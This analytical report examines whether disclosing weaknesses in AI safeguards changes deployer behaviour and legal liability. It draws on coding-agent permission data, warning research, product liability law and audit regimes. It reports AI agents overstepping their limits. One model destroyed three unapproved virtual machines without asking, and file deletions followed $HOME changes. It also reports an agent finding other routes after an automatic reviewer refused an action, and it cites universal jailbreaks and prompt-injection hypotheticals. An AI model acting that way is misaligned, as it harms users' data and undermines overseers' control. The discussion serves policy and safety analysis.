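Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve most prompts, and the rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans the agent presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. Users clearly read some of what the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan just because they want the program built differently, so the gap is not purely a difference in attention.

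Many users also change their settings to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly as permissive.

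OpenAI has observed similar behaviour with its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users frustrated by approval requests switch to a "Full Access" mode, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand. Among OpenAI's internal users, a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". These people presumably know more than most about how AI agents fail, so a clearer warning might not have helped much.

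When deployers don't act on what they are told, it is often because the safer setting gets in the way of their work. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's user forum about an earlier model, a Codex user says the agent could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts, so the user turned on full access. The user later found about 240 GB of files missing.

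Reducing the number of approval prompts removes much of the reason to turn them off. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode, but an automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found another way to proceed after 4 of the refusals, and only 3 actions reached a person.

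People may read 3 prompts more carefully than 720, but Trębacz and colleagues did not test this. The automatic reviewer can also be wrong, and the researchers warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. For the payment agent, the company could let the cap cover routine payments and ask the clerk only about changes to a supplier's bank details. The clerk would then have fewer requests to read, and each would concern a common sign of fraud.

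Anthropic has also stopped relying on users to correct their own broad rules. Auto mode ignores any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, and the rule applies again only when the user switches to another mode.

### A warning before the files disappeared

In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files while working as a programming agent. One technology investor lost almost everything on a Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, confirmed that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports.

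The deletions mostly happened in full-access mode, with both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer switched off. The model tried to make a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

OpenAI had described this kind of danger in a system card in late June, and did so again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July. Both warn that the model goes beyond what users intend more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. In one example from inside OpenAI, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

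Both versions advise users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks. That advice is hard to turn into a safer set-up, because full-access mode doesn't stop to ask for approval, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were prompted for approval. The passage also doesn't mention the sandbox. A condition of use such as "keep the sandbox on, or work on a computer with a separate backup" would have limited the loss even if nobody was watching.

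The warning was also easy to miss. The July card opens with the six points that OpenAI considers most important. The first is mainly about the model's hacking abilities, and only its last sentence mentions the tendency to overstep. None of the six includes advice to supervise the agent. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that the model "remains strong" on a test of whether it avoids overwriting users' data, which could reassure a hurried reader.

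A more useful detail in the card was OpenAI's finding that the behaviour could be more pronounced when the agent's standing instructions emphasised persistence. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* highlighted this after the deletions. OpenAI presented the finding as an observation about the model, but could have written it as an instruction to deployers not to tell the agent to keep going at all costs.

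In this case, the provider disclosed a real danger without naming the setting that would have contained it. The case does not prove that users ignore disclosures, because the people who lost files may not have read the card. Anyone who read it and kept the sandbox on would have had no lost files to report.

OpenAI then changed the product as well as its advice. According to Slashdot, Sottiaux said the company was updating the model's standing instructions, guiding more users towards safer permission modes, and adding safeguards to the software around the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the newer model was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

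### What older warnings achieved

Researchers have studied warnings on consumer products for much longer. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 243 results from 66 articles, treats attention, comprehension and behaviour as separate outcomes, so a warning can do well on one and poorly on another.

In *Sugary drink warnings*, Grummon and colleagues combined 23 experiments involving more than 16,000 people. The warnings increased how much people thought about the health effects by 0.65 standard deviations, but reduced how much they bought or drank by only 0.17.

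If these results follow a bell curve, someone who saw a warning would think more about health than someone who saw no warning in about 68% of pairs, and would buy or drink less in about 55%. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. A standards body that asked deployers only whether a disclosure had made them think could therefore greatly overestimate its effect on what they do.

The content of a warning matters too. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies, which had 22,549 participants according to UNC Hussman, the university's journalism school. Warnings about specific health harms generally worked better than warnings about addiction. By analogy, telling deployers that "a hidden instruction can make the agent pay a stranger" might work better than telling them that "the agent may behave unexpectedly".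 But people who want to quit don't always do so, and deployers who want to restrict an agent may not either.

Drug warnings are a closer parallel, because doctors are professionals who make decisions on behalf of others, as deployers often do. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of what happened after FDA warnings. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none.

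When the regulator recommended closer monitoring of patients, doctors generally prescribed the drug less, but monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. Monitoring takes repeated work, unlike the single decision not to prescribe a drug. An AI deployer might similarly set a cap once but soon stop following an instruction to check the agent's records every week. Warnings about one group of patients also often reduced prescribing to others.

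The best-known example is the warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used records from 11 US health plans to compare trends before and after the warnings of 2003 and 2004. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31% lower than expected from the earlier trend. It was also about 24% lower among young adults and 15% lower among older adults, although the warnings mainly concerned children and adolescents.

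Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Lu and colleagues used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts and suggested that some young people had gone without treatment they needed. Critics replied that the proxy was poor, and the number of completed suicides did not change. The fall in prescribing is much better established than any harm it caused.

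A warning about an AI agent could also push a deployer towards a worse alternative. A company that stopped using the payment agent after a warning about its filter would go back to having staff pay every invoice, and fraudsters already send those staff convincing emails. The disclosure should therefore include a safer way to keep using the product, if there is one.

### Alerts that drivers could reverse

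In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Autopilot can steer and adjust the car's speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. The remedy was a software update that made some alerts more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose automatic steering.

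In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the update was enough. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

The alerts may have prevented some crashes, even though others happened after the update. Whether or not they did, the regulator's point about opting in applies to AI products. A protection that users have to turn on does nothing for those who ignore the message, and users may turn off a protection that annoys them if doing so is easy. Suspending automatic steering, by contrast, takes effect even if the driver ignores every alert.

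The payment cap could have the same weakness. If the clerk can raise it from the screen that reports a blocked payment, a hijacked agent only has to persuade the clerk to raise it. The provider could require that only the finance director raise the cap, and only outside that screen.

### Blank limitations and stated error rates

Deployers cannot act on a limitation that the provider has not written down. Model cards describe a model's training, intended uses and limitations. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that developers on Hugging Face filled in the training section most consistently. The sections they most often left out included limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

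The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models rose moderately. This gives developers a reason to write better cards, but downloads measure only adoption. Someone can download a model because its card looks professional, without reading the limitations.

Even when a provider states an error rate, people may not keep it in mind. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large online experiments in which people made predictions with a model's help. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people then observed affected how much they trusted it, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure.

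A successful prompt injection attack may leave no visible sign. A deployer who reads that a filter misses 1% of attacks, then sees no thefts for six months, might conclude that the filter is better than the provider claimed, even if no capable attacker has tried yet.

A warning attached to a particular answer can work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and their own answers were more often correct. The improvement seemed to come from people relying less on wrong answers, though some still relied on them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

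However, a model following an attacker's instructions could leave out the doubt. Lorica recommends basing confidence figures on past accuracy instead of asking the model, because a precise-looking number can become "decoration rather than evidence". For the payment agent, ordinary code would provide a more reliable cue, such as a notice that the company has never paid this account before.

### Companies as readers

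Nearly all of this evidence concerns individual programmers, shoppers, doctors and drivers. There is much less evidence on how companies respond when an AI provider tells them that a mitigation is incomplete, although most disclosure rules are written for companies.

A company could act on disclosures better than an individual because one administrator can change the settings for everyone. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to turn off the checks entirely. But Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, and they had reasons other than safety. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so a company might adopt it for speed without reading the safety data.

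A company could also respond worse, because the person who reads the disclosure may not control the settings. A purchasing manager might receive the payment agent's documentation, a lawyer might check it, and an IT contractor who hasn't seen it might decide which bank account to connect. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone lowering the cap.

Providers can often see their customers' settings, so they are well placed to find out what companies do. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for its largest customers at first, to give administrators time to review the change, and in October it said it would email them before making auto mode the default. A provider in Anthropic's position could send half its customers a general description of a weakness, and the other half the same description plus a recommended setting and a link to change it. It could compare how many in each group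 had changed the setting after a month, and how many had changed it back after six months.

The payment agent's provider could run this test during installation. Half the new customers would receive the standard documentation and a preset limit of $2,000 a day. The other half would have to enter their own limit, next to a sentence explaining that a hijacked agent could spend that much every day. The second version is specific, appears when customers choose a limit and requires them to act, but it might still do worse if busy customers entered a very large number to avoid later interruptions.

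## Whether disclosure raises or lowers legal liability

If a provider warns customers that a hijacked agent could spend $2,000 every day, either side might present that warning to a jury after a theft. The provider could use it to show that it had warned the customer, and the customer's lawyer to show that the provider knew about the weakness and sold the agent anyway.

A provider that never mentions the filter's misses can also face a claim that it failed to warn users, and one that advertises the agent as secure can face a claim of deception. The weakness will probably come out in court even if the manual omits it, because test results and internal emails will usually mention it and the other side can demand them.

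How much an admission raises liability depends on what the claimant has to prove. US product liability law mostly concerns risks that the maker could foresee, and any provider can foresee prompt injection, since government agencies publish warnings about it. For such a well-known weakness, a written admission adds little to the basic claim. It could still lead to punitive damages, which courts can award for especially bad conduct, such as knowing about a danger and ignoring it. An admission raises liability more when the provider has found a weakness that nobody else knows about, which is also when deployers most need the information.

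### Warnings and safer designs in US law

American product liability is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary by the American Law Institute, does not bind courts, but many of them draw on it. An outline from NYU Law quotes its definitions of a defective product. Apart from manufacturing mistakes, such as a cracked part, there are two kinds of defect:

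- A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- Instructions or warnings are inadequate if reasonable ones could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

*Restatement Third, Torts* explains that in most design cases, the claimant has to show that a safer alternative was available at the time of sale. For a payment agent with a filter but no payment cap, the obvious alternative is to add a cap. The provider could reply that some customers pay large invoices, but it could have let those customers set a higher cap. Someone harmed by a model's false advice has a harder case, because no known design caps that harm. The claimant might have to find a competing model that makes measurably fewer mistakes.

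A provider cannot defeat a design claim just by pointing to warnings in its manual. Under Comment l, an official note to the same section, a safer design is preferable to a warning that leaves much of the risk in place, if the company can reasonably adopt that design. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether warnings can cure dangerous designs, quotes the comment's conclusion that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". But if no safer design is feasible, adequate warnings will normally be enough.

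FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent warning against it, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. Other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the maker despite the warning.

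The previous Restatement was more favorable to sellers. It let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and it did not treat a product as defective if following the warning made it safe. Some courts may still prefer that rule, so the same manual could protect a provider better in one state than in another.

Claims about missing warnings are easy to bring. Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, the law professors who helped write the newer Restatement, once called this area of law little more than an "empty shell" because a claimant could reach a jury with so little. After an accident, a lawyer can nearly always think of a warning that might have prevented it. This gives providers a reason to disclose weaknesses, but also a reason to warn about everything.

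Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence deals with a related worry, that repairing a product after an accident will be taken as an admission of fault. In federal court, a claimant cannot use a later repair or warning to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company disputes that. State rules vary, and California's does not apply to strict liability claims about defective products.

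The rule covers only measures that a company takes after the claimant's injury. Suppose someone who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 sued OpenAI. The rule would stop the claimant from using the safeguards OpenAI added afterwards to prove a defect. It would not exclude the June system card, which warned that the model sometimes went beyond what users intended. Both sides might want the jury to read that warning.

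Many federal courts admit a company's own report on what went wrong, because they hold that the rule against using later repairs to prove fault does not cover investigations. A provider that publishes a frank account of an incident can therefore have less legal protection than one that quietly fixes the problem.

### Warnings under the new EU directive

The EU gives warnings less weight. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems that customers use as an online service. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The directive can also cover an older agent if the provider substantially modifies the agent after that date, perhaps by replacing the underlying model.

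Injured people do not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its labelling and instructions, but according to a recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use includes use by people who lose concentration, so an instruction that tired users will predictably ignore gives the manufacturer little protection from liability.

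Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. They also cannot pay a victim less because an attacker helped cause the damage, which matters for any product open to prompt injection. They may be able to pay less if the victim was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear condition of use.

Withholding information also does little to protect a manufacturer. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could become such rules once they apply.

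Manufacturers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it. The defence does not depend on what a particular company knew, so a provider cannot qualify for it by not testing for prompt injection.

However, the company that installs the payment agent could not use the directive to recover stolen money. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss. The company would have to rely on its contract or on other national laws. A person whose programming agent deleted family photos might have a claim, unless a free backup existed, but could not claim for work files.

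Disclosure can still determine which company pays. If a defective model makes a product defective, the victim can sue both the model's developer and the firm that built the product. The developer has a defence if the product's own design was to blame. That defence would be much stronger if the developer had written that any system built on its model must limit the harm a hijacked model can do, and the firm had ignored this.

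The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to prevent it when they decide whether the product is defective. A company that sells a prompt-injection filter as a separate product could come under this rule if the filter missed an attack that led to one of the harms the directive covers.

### Companies accused of saying too little

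Four recent disputes concern companies that allegedly disclosed too little or claimed too much. Only one has produced a finding against the company.

| Company | Main accusation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | Falsely claimed to meet cybersecurity standards | $9.8 million settlement in 2025, no finding of liability |
| SolarWinds | Misled investors about its security | Regulator dropped the case in 2025, no finding of liability |
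| Tesla | Sold a defective driver-assistance system with inadequate warnings | $243 million jury verdict in 2025, under appeal |
| OpenAI | Presented ChatGPT as safe and did not adequately disclose known risks | Eight states sued in October 2026, no findings yet |

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina sold federal agencies systems with vulnerable software for more than seven years. It also alleged that Illumina falsely represented that the software met cybersecurity standards, including ones from ISO and NIST. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that Illumina denied the accusations and said it had settled to avoid expense and uncertainty.

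A former Illumina director brought the original suit under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The director received $1.9 million. An employee who knew the real miss rate could bring the same kind of suit against an AI provider that sold to federal agencies and falsely claimed to follow a disclosure standard.

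SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 its customers discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer in 2023, alleging that the company's public statements about security contradicted its internal assessments.

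In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claim that the company had inadequately warned investors about the risk of cyberattacks. But the judge let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website about its access controls and password practices. The specific statement about protections therefore caused more legal trouble than the general warning that attacks might succeed.

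No court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that the two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. In November the SEC dropped the case permanently, with no settlement conditions except a waiver of claims against the government. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the dismissal was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

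American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that, while the case was open, industry leaders feared it would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security officers from documenting vulnerabilities. That fear is reasonable, but the SEC's theory depended on a mismatch between internal documents and public claims. A company can remove that mismatch by making its public claims more accurate or by keeping fewer internal records. An AI standard should make the second option harder by requiring written test records.

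### The Autopilot verdict

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through a Florida intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

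Tesla's manual told drivers to stay attentive. But the claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. With such a restriction, the car would have enforced a condition of use. The name and Tesla's advertising also weakened the manual's message. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

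The jury did not explain how much weight it gave each argument. The plaintiffs were bystanders or their families, which also matters because in most states a driver who bore most of the blame would have collected nothing. A manual can therefore protect a company better against a user who ignored it than against a stranger who never had a chance to read it. For the payment agent, that stranger might be a supplier whose bank details leaked.

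In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that it had no duty to warn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the punitive award on the grounds that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible. If the appeal court accepted only that argument, Tesla would still owe the $43 million.

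### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states also accuse OpenAI of violating state consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

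OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also conceded that "no system can be perfect". Such a general concession is unlikely to be much of a defence if the states prove that OpenAI knew about specific dangers and gave customers the opposite impression.

A company that overstates its safeguards is particularly exposed to consumer protection suits, because a state can generally challenge a misleading statement without proving that a safer design existed. The sums can also be large. Meta reached an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

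Florida sued OpenAI in June. The suit combines consumer protection, product liability and failure-to-warn claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The same attorney general's office has supported Tesla's appeal in the Autopilot case, Electrek reports. So a provider cannot easily predict from one case how a state will treat a different product with incomplete mitigations.

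### What error rates did to mock jurors

Providers may worry that jurors will hold any admitted error rate against them. Researchers tested a similar concern with a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan. Some participants read that an AI tool had also checked the scan, and some of those also read the tool's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

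| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with error rate | 34% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found the bleed, with error rate | 48.8% |

When the AI had missed the bleed, the error rate was the share of its "no bleed" results that were wrong (1%). Participants may have thought that a bleed missed by such an accurate tool was hard to spot. When the AI had found the bleed, the error rate was the share of its alarms that were false, which gave participants a reason to excuse a radiologist who had disagreed with it. The researcher Michael Bernstein concludes in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability".

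These results are encouraging for deployers, because the radiologist used the AI but had not built it. A hospital that receives error rates from its supplier may be able to use them in its defence, so it has a legal reason to ask for them. Jurors might treat the supplier differently and read the same 1% error rate as an admission.

Jurors might also be harsher on a company that knew its filter missed 1% of attacks and still gave the agent access to an account without a cap. The radiologist had no comparable safeguard to omit. The participants also read a short description and didn't hear opposing lawyers argue over what the rate meant. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 people, indicates that how the radiologist worked with the AI also affected perceived liability. So stating a rate may help less if the deployer didn't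 act sensibly on it.

### How the type of control changes the claim

The payment agent's provider could describe the same filter in several ways, and each would leave it open to a different claim.

| What the provider does | Most likely claim after a loss |
|---|---|
| Does not mention that the filter misses attacks | Failure to warn |
| Calls the filter a boundary that no attack can cross | False or misleading statement |
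| Describes the filter accurately but adds no cap | Defective design, because a cap was feasible |
| Describes the filter accurately and adds a working cap | A harm that the cap does not cover |

Calling the filter a boundary is the easiest mistake to prove, because one hostile email that gets through shows the statement was false. Describing the filter accurately removes that claim, but the cap is still missing. Accurate disclosure protects the provider much more where no boundary is feasible, as with false advice, because an adequate warning is then normally enough under comment l.

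American courts often limit product liability claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to their contract, so the wording of the disclosure matters even more. Under US sales law, a factual statement about a product can become an express warranty, which the buyer can enforce even if the seller honestly believed the statement. A provider that states a limit of $2,000 a day may therefore be liable if two simultaneous payments take the day's total to $2,500, whereas a competitor that advertises only "robust payment controls" has promised almost nothing.

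The law can discourage the most useful kind of disclosure by giving vague wording a legal advantage. A provider can protect itself by stating the conditions of use alongside a mitigation's limits. A standard could also remove the advantage of vague wording by requiring every provider to state these limits.

### Safe harbours for honest disclosure

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. US legislators have used safe harbours for several kinds of disclosure.

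One precedent is the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in 1998. Companies were trying to repair software that might fail at the start of 2000, and many would not tell customers how far they had got because they feared lawsuits. The Act generally stopped claimants from using a company's readiness disclosures as evidence that the statements in them were true. It did not excuse the company if its software then failed. The Act was temporary, and the year 2000 problem, unlike prompt injection, had a deadline and a known repair.

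Since 1995, US securities law has protected some company forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have refused to accept boilerplate as meaningful. Ohio gives businesses a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, so protection there depends on what a company does as well as what it discloses.

The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from June 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about their models, including known limitations and failure modes. The bill would not protect a developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud.

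The best argument for a safe harbour is that one company's disclosure can protect many other people. If a provider discloses a new way to hijack agents, other deployers can restrict their agents before attackers use the method. The provider bears most of the legal risk of disclosing but gets only a small part of the benefit. A safe harbour would also reduce the temptation to stop recording test results, or to route them through lawyers to keep them confidential.

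However, full immunity would let providers use disclosure as a substitute for safer design. A provider could publish an accurate miss rate, leave out the cap and make its customers cover every theft. Professionals might understand the disclosure, but a patient or client would bear the harm without having read it. The coin-jar experiments suggest another danger, since advisors who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave worse advice. Where a law already requires disclosure, legislators may see no reason to grant immunity in exchange for it.

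A court would also have to decide whether each disclosure was honest enough to qualify for protection. "The filter may miss some attacks" is true, but it should not get the same protection as a measured miss rate and a list of the harms that no mitigation limits. Someone would have to check the provider's test records to see whether an estimate was made carefully or chosen because it suited the provider.

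A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Like the 1998 law, it could bar claimants from using a disclosure to prove a defect but let them prove the defect with other evidence. Victims could still argue that a cap was feasible, and the provider would still be liable for false statements. If the provider used its disclosure to prove to the jury that it had warned the customer, it should lose the protection, because otherwise the jury could consider the disclosure only in the provider's favor.

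Such a rule may also reduce the punitive damages victims recover, because the disclosure is sometimes their best evidence that the provider knew about a danger. Protecting only disclosures made soon after the provider discovers a weakness would lessen this problem, since a provider that had hidden the weakness for a year would not qualify.

EU countries have less freedom to experiment. The 2024 directive bars them from adopting stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers, so a national law could not give a provider immunity from claims under the directive in return for an honest manual.

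## Whether auditors can check what is disclosed

Any rule that rewards honest disclosure of weak mitigations needs someone outside the company to check the disclosures. Large American companies have followed a similar rule for their accounts since late 2004. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, requires managers to report each year on whether their financial controls work. A control might require two people to approve a payment, for example. Managers must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls.

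### How often companies admit weak financial controls

Hidden weaknesses don't appear in any list, so it is hard to measure how many companies hide them. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, therefore studied companies that later corrected accounting errors caused by weak controls. They then examined the control reports that had accompanied the original accounts.

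Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years. Most of the others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed to raise money, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or managers had recently changed. These are only correlations, but they fit the explanation that newcomers can blame a weakness on their predecessors.

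The study covers only weaknesses that led to errors the company later corrected. It leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error, so the true share of weaknesses that companies disclose could be higher. The study also doesn't measure how much worse the reports would have been without auditors.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu suggests why managers might not disclose weaknesses. They examined 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News (2015), 134 of them, or about 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had not. The American Accounting Association notes that this was true even where there was evidence of deliberate misstatement. Managers who have disclosed a weakness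 can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

An AI provider's lawyers could draw the same lesson. A standard could make silence risky too by requiring a review, after every serious incident, of whether the provider already knew about the weakness and whether it had told anyone.

### Three kinds of audit report

Auditors in other fields already examine imperfect protections and report on what they find.

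| | SOC 2 report | Common Criteria evaluation | Notified body's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner checks | Whether a service company's controls worked, often over several months | Whether a product meets its security requirements against a stated strength of attacker | Whether a medical device and its risk file meet EU rules |
| Who pays | The service company | Usually the vendor | The device maker |
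| What the reader sees | Customers get the tests, the exceptions and a list of controls they must supply | The public gets the requirements and a summary of the evaluation | The public gets a certificate and, for the riskiest devices, a summary that covers residual risks |

Accountants write SOC 2 reports, mostly about companies that store or process other companies' data. For the payment agent, the accountant might sample 25 changes to customers' payment caps and find that two had no recorded approval. The report would list this as an exception, even if the overall opinion was favourable. It would also list conditions of use, which are controls that the provider expects its customers to supply, such as limiting who can raise the cap.

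However, the provider describes its own system and chooses the controls meant to meet the SOC 2 criteria, so it could get a clean report without anyone having attacked its email filter.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. The laboratory records residual vulnerabilities, which only an attacker stronger than the evaluation assumes could exploit, in a technical report that buyers usually don't receive. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, which suits a smart card better than an agent whose model changes every few months.

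EU governments authorise notified bodies, which are mostly private organisations, to assess medical devices. These bodies review the maker's reasoning as well as its test results, so they can ask why the maker wrote a warning when it could have fitted a guard. Nobody preparing a SOC 2 report has to ask why a company disclosed that its payment agent has no cap instead of adding one.

Document reviews can miss fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from the notified body TÜV Rheinland. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. EU law now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

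### Who evaluates AI safeguards now

Most outside testing of AI safeguards is voluntary, and evaluators differ in what they can examine and publish. Some attack the safeguards directly. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported that in every system it tested it had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. Hours of expert effort are useful alongside a miss rate because they indicate what kind of attacker a safeguard might deter.

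The US government tests models too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Semafor reported that the White House later finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models but would not say whether it would publish the framework. A deployer who doesn't know what a review covered can't rely on a statement that a model passed it.

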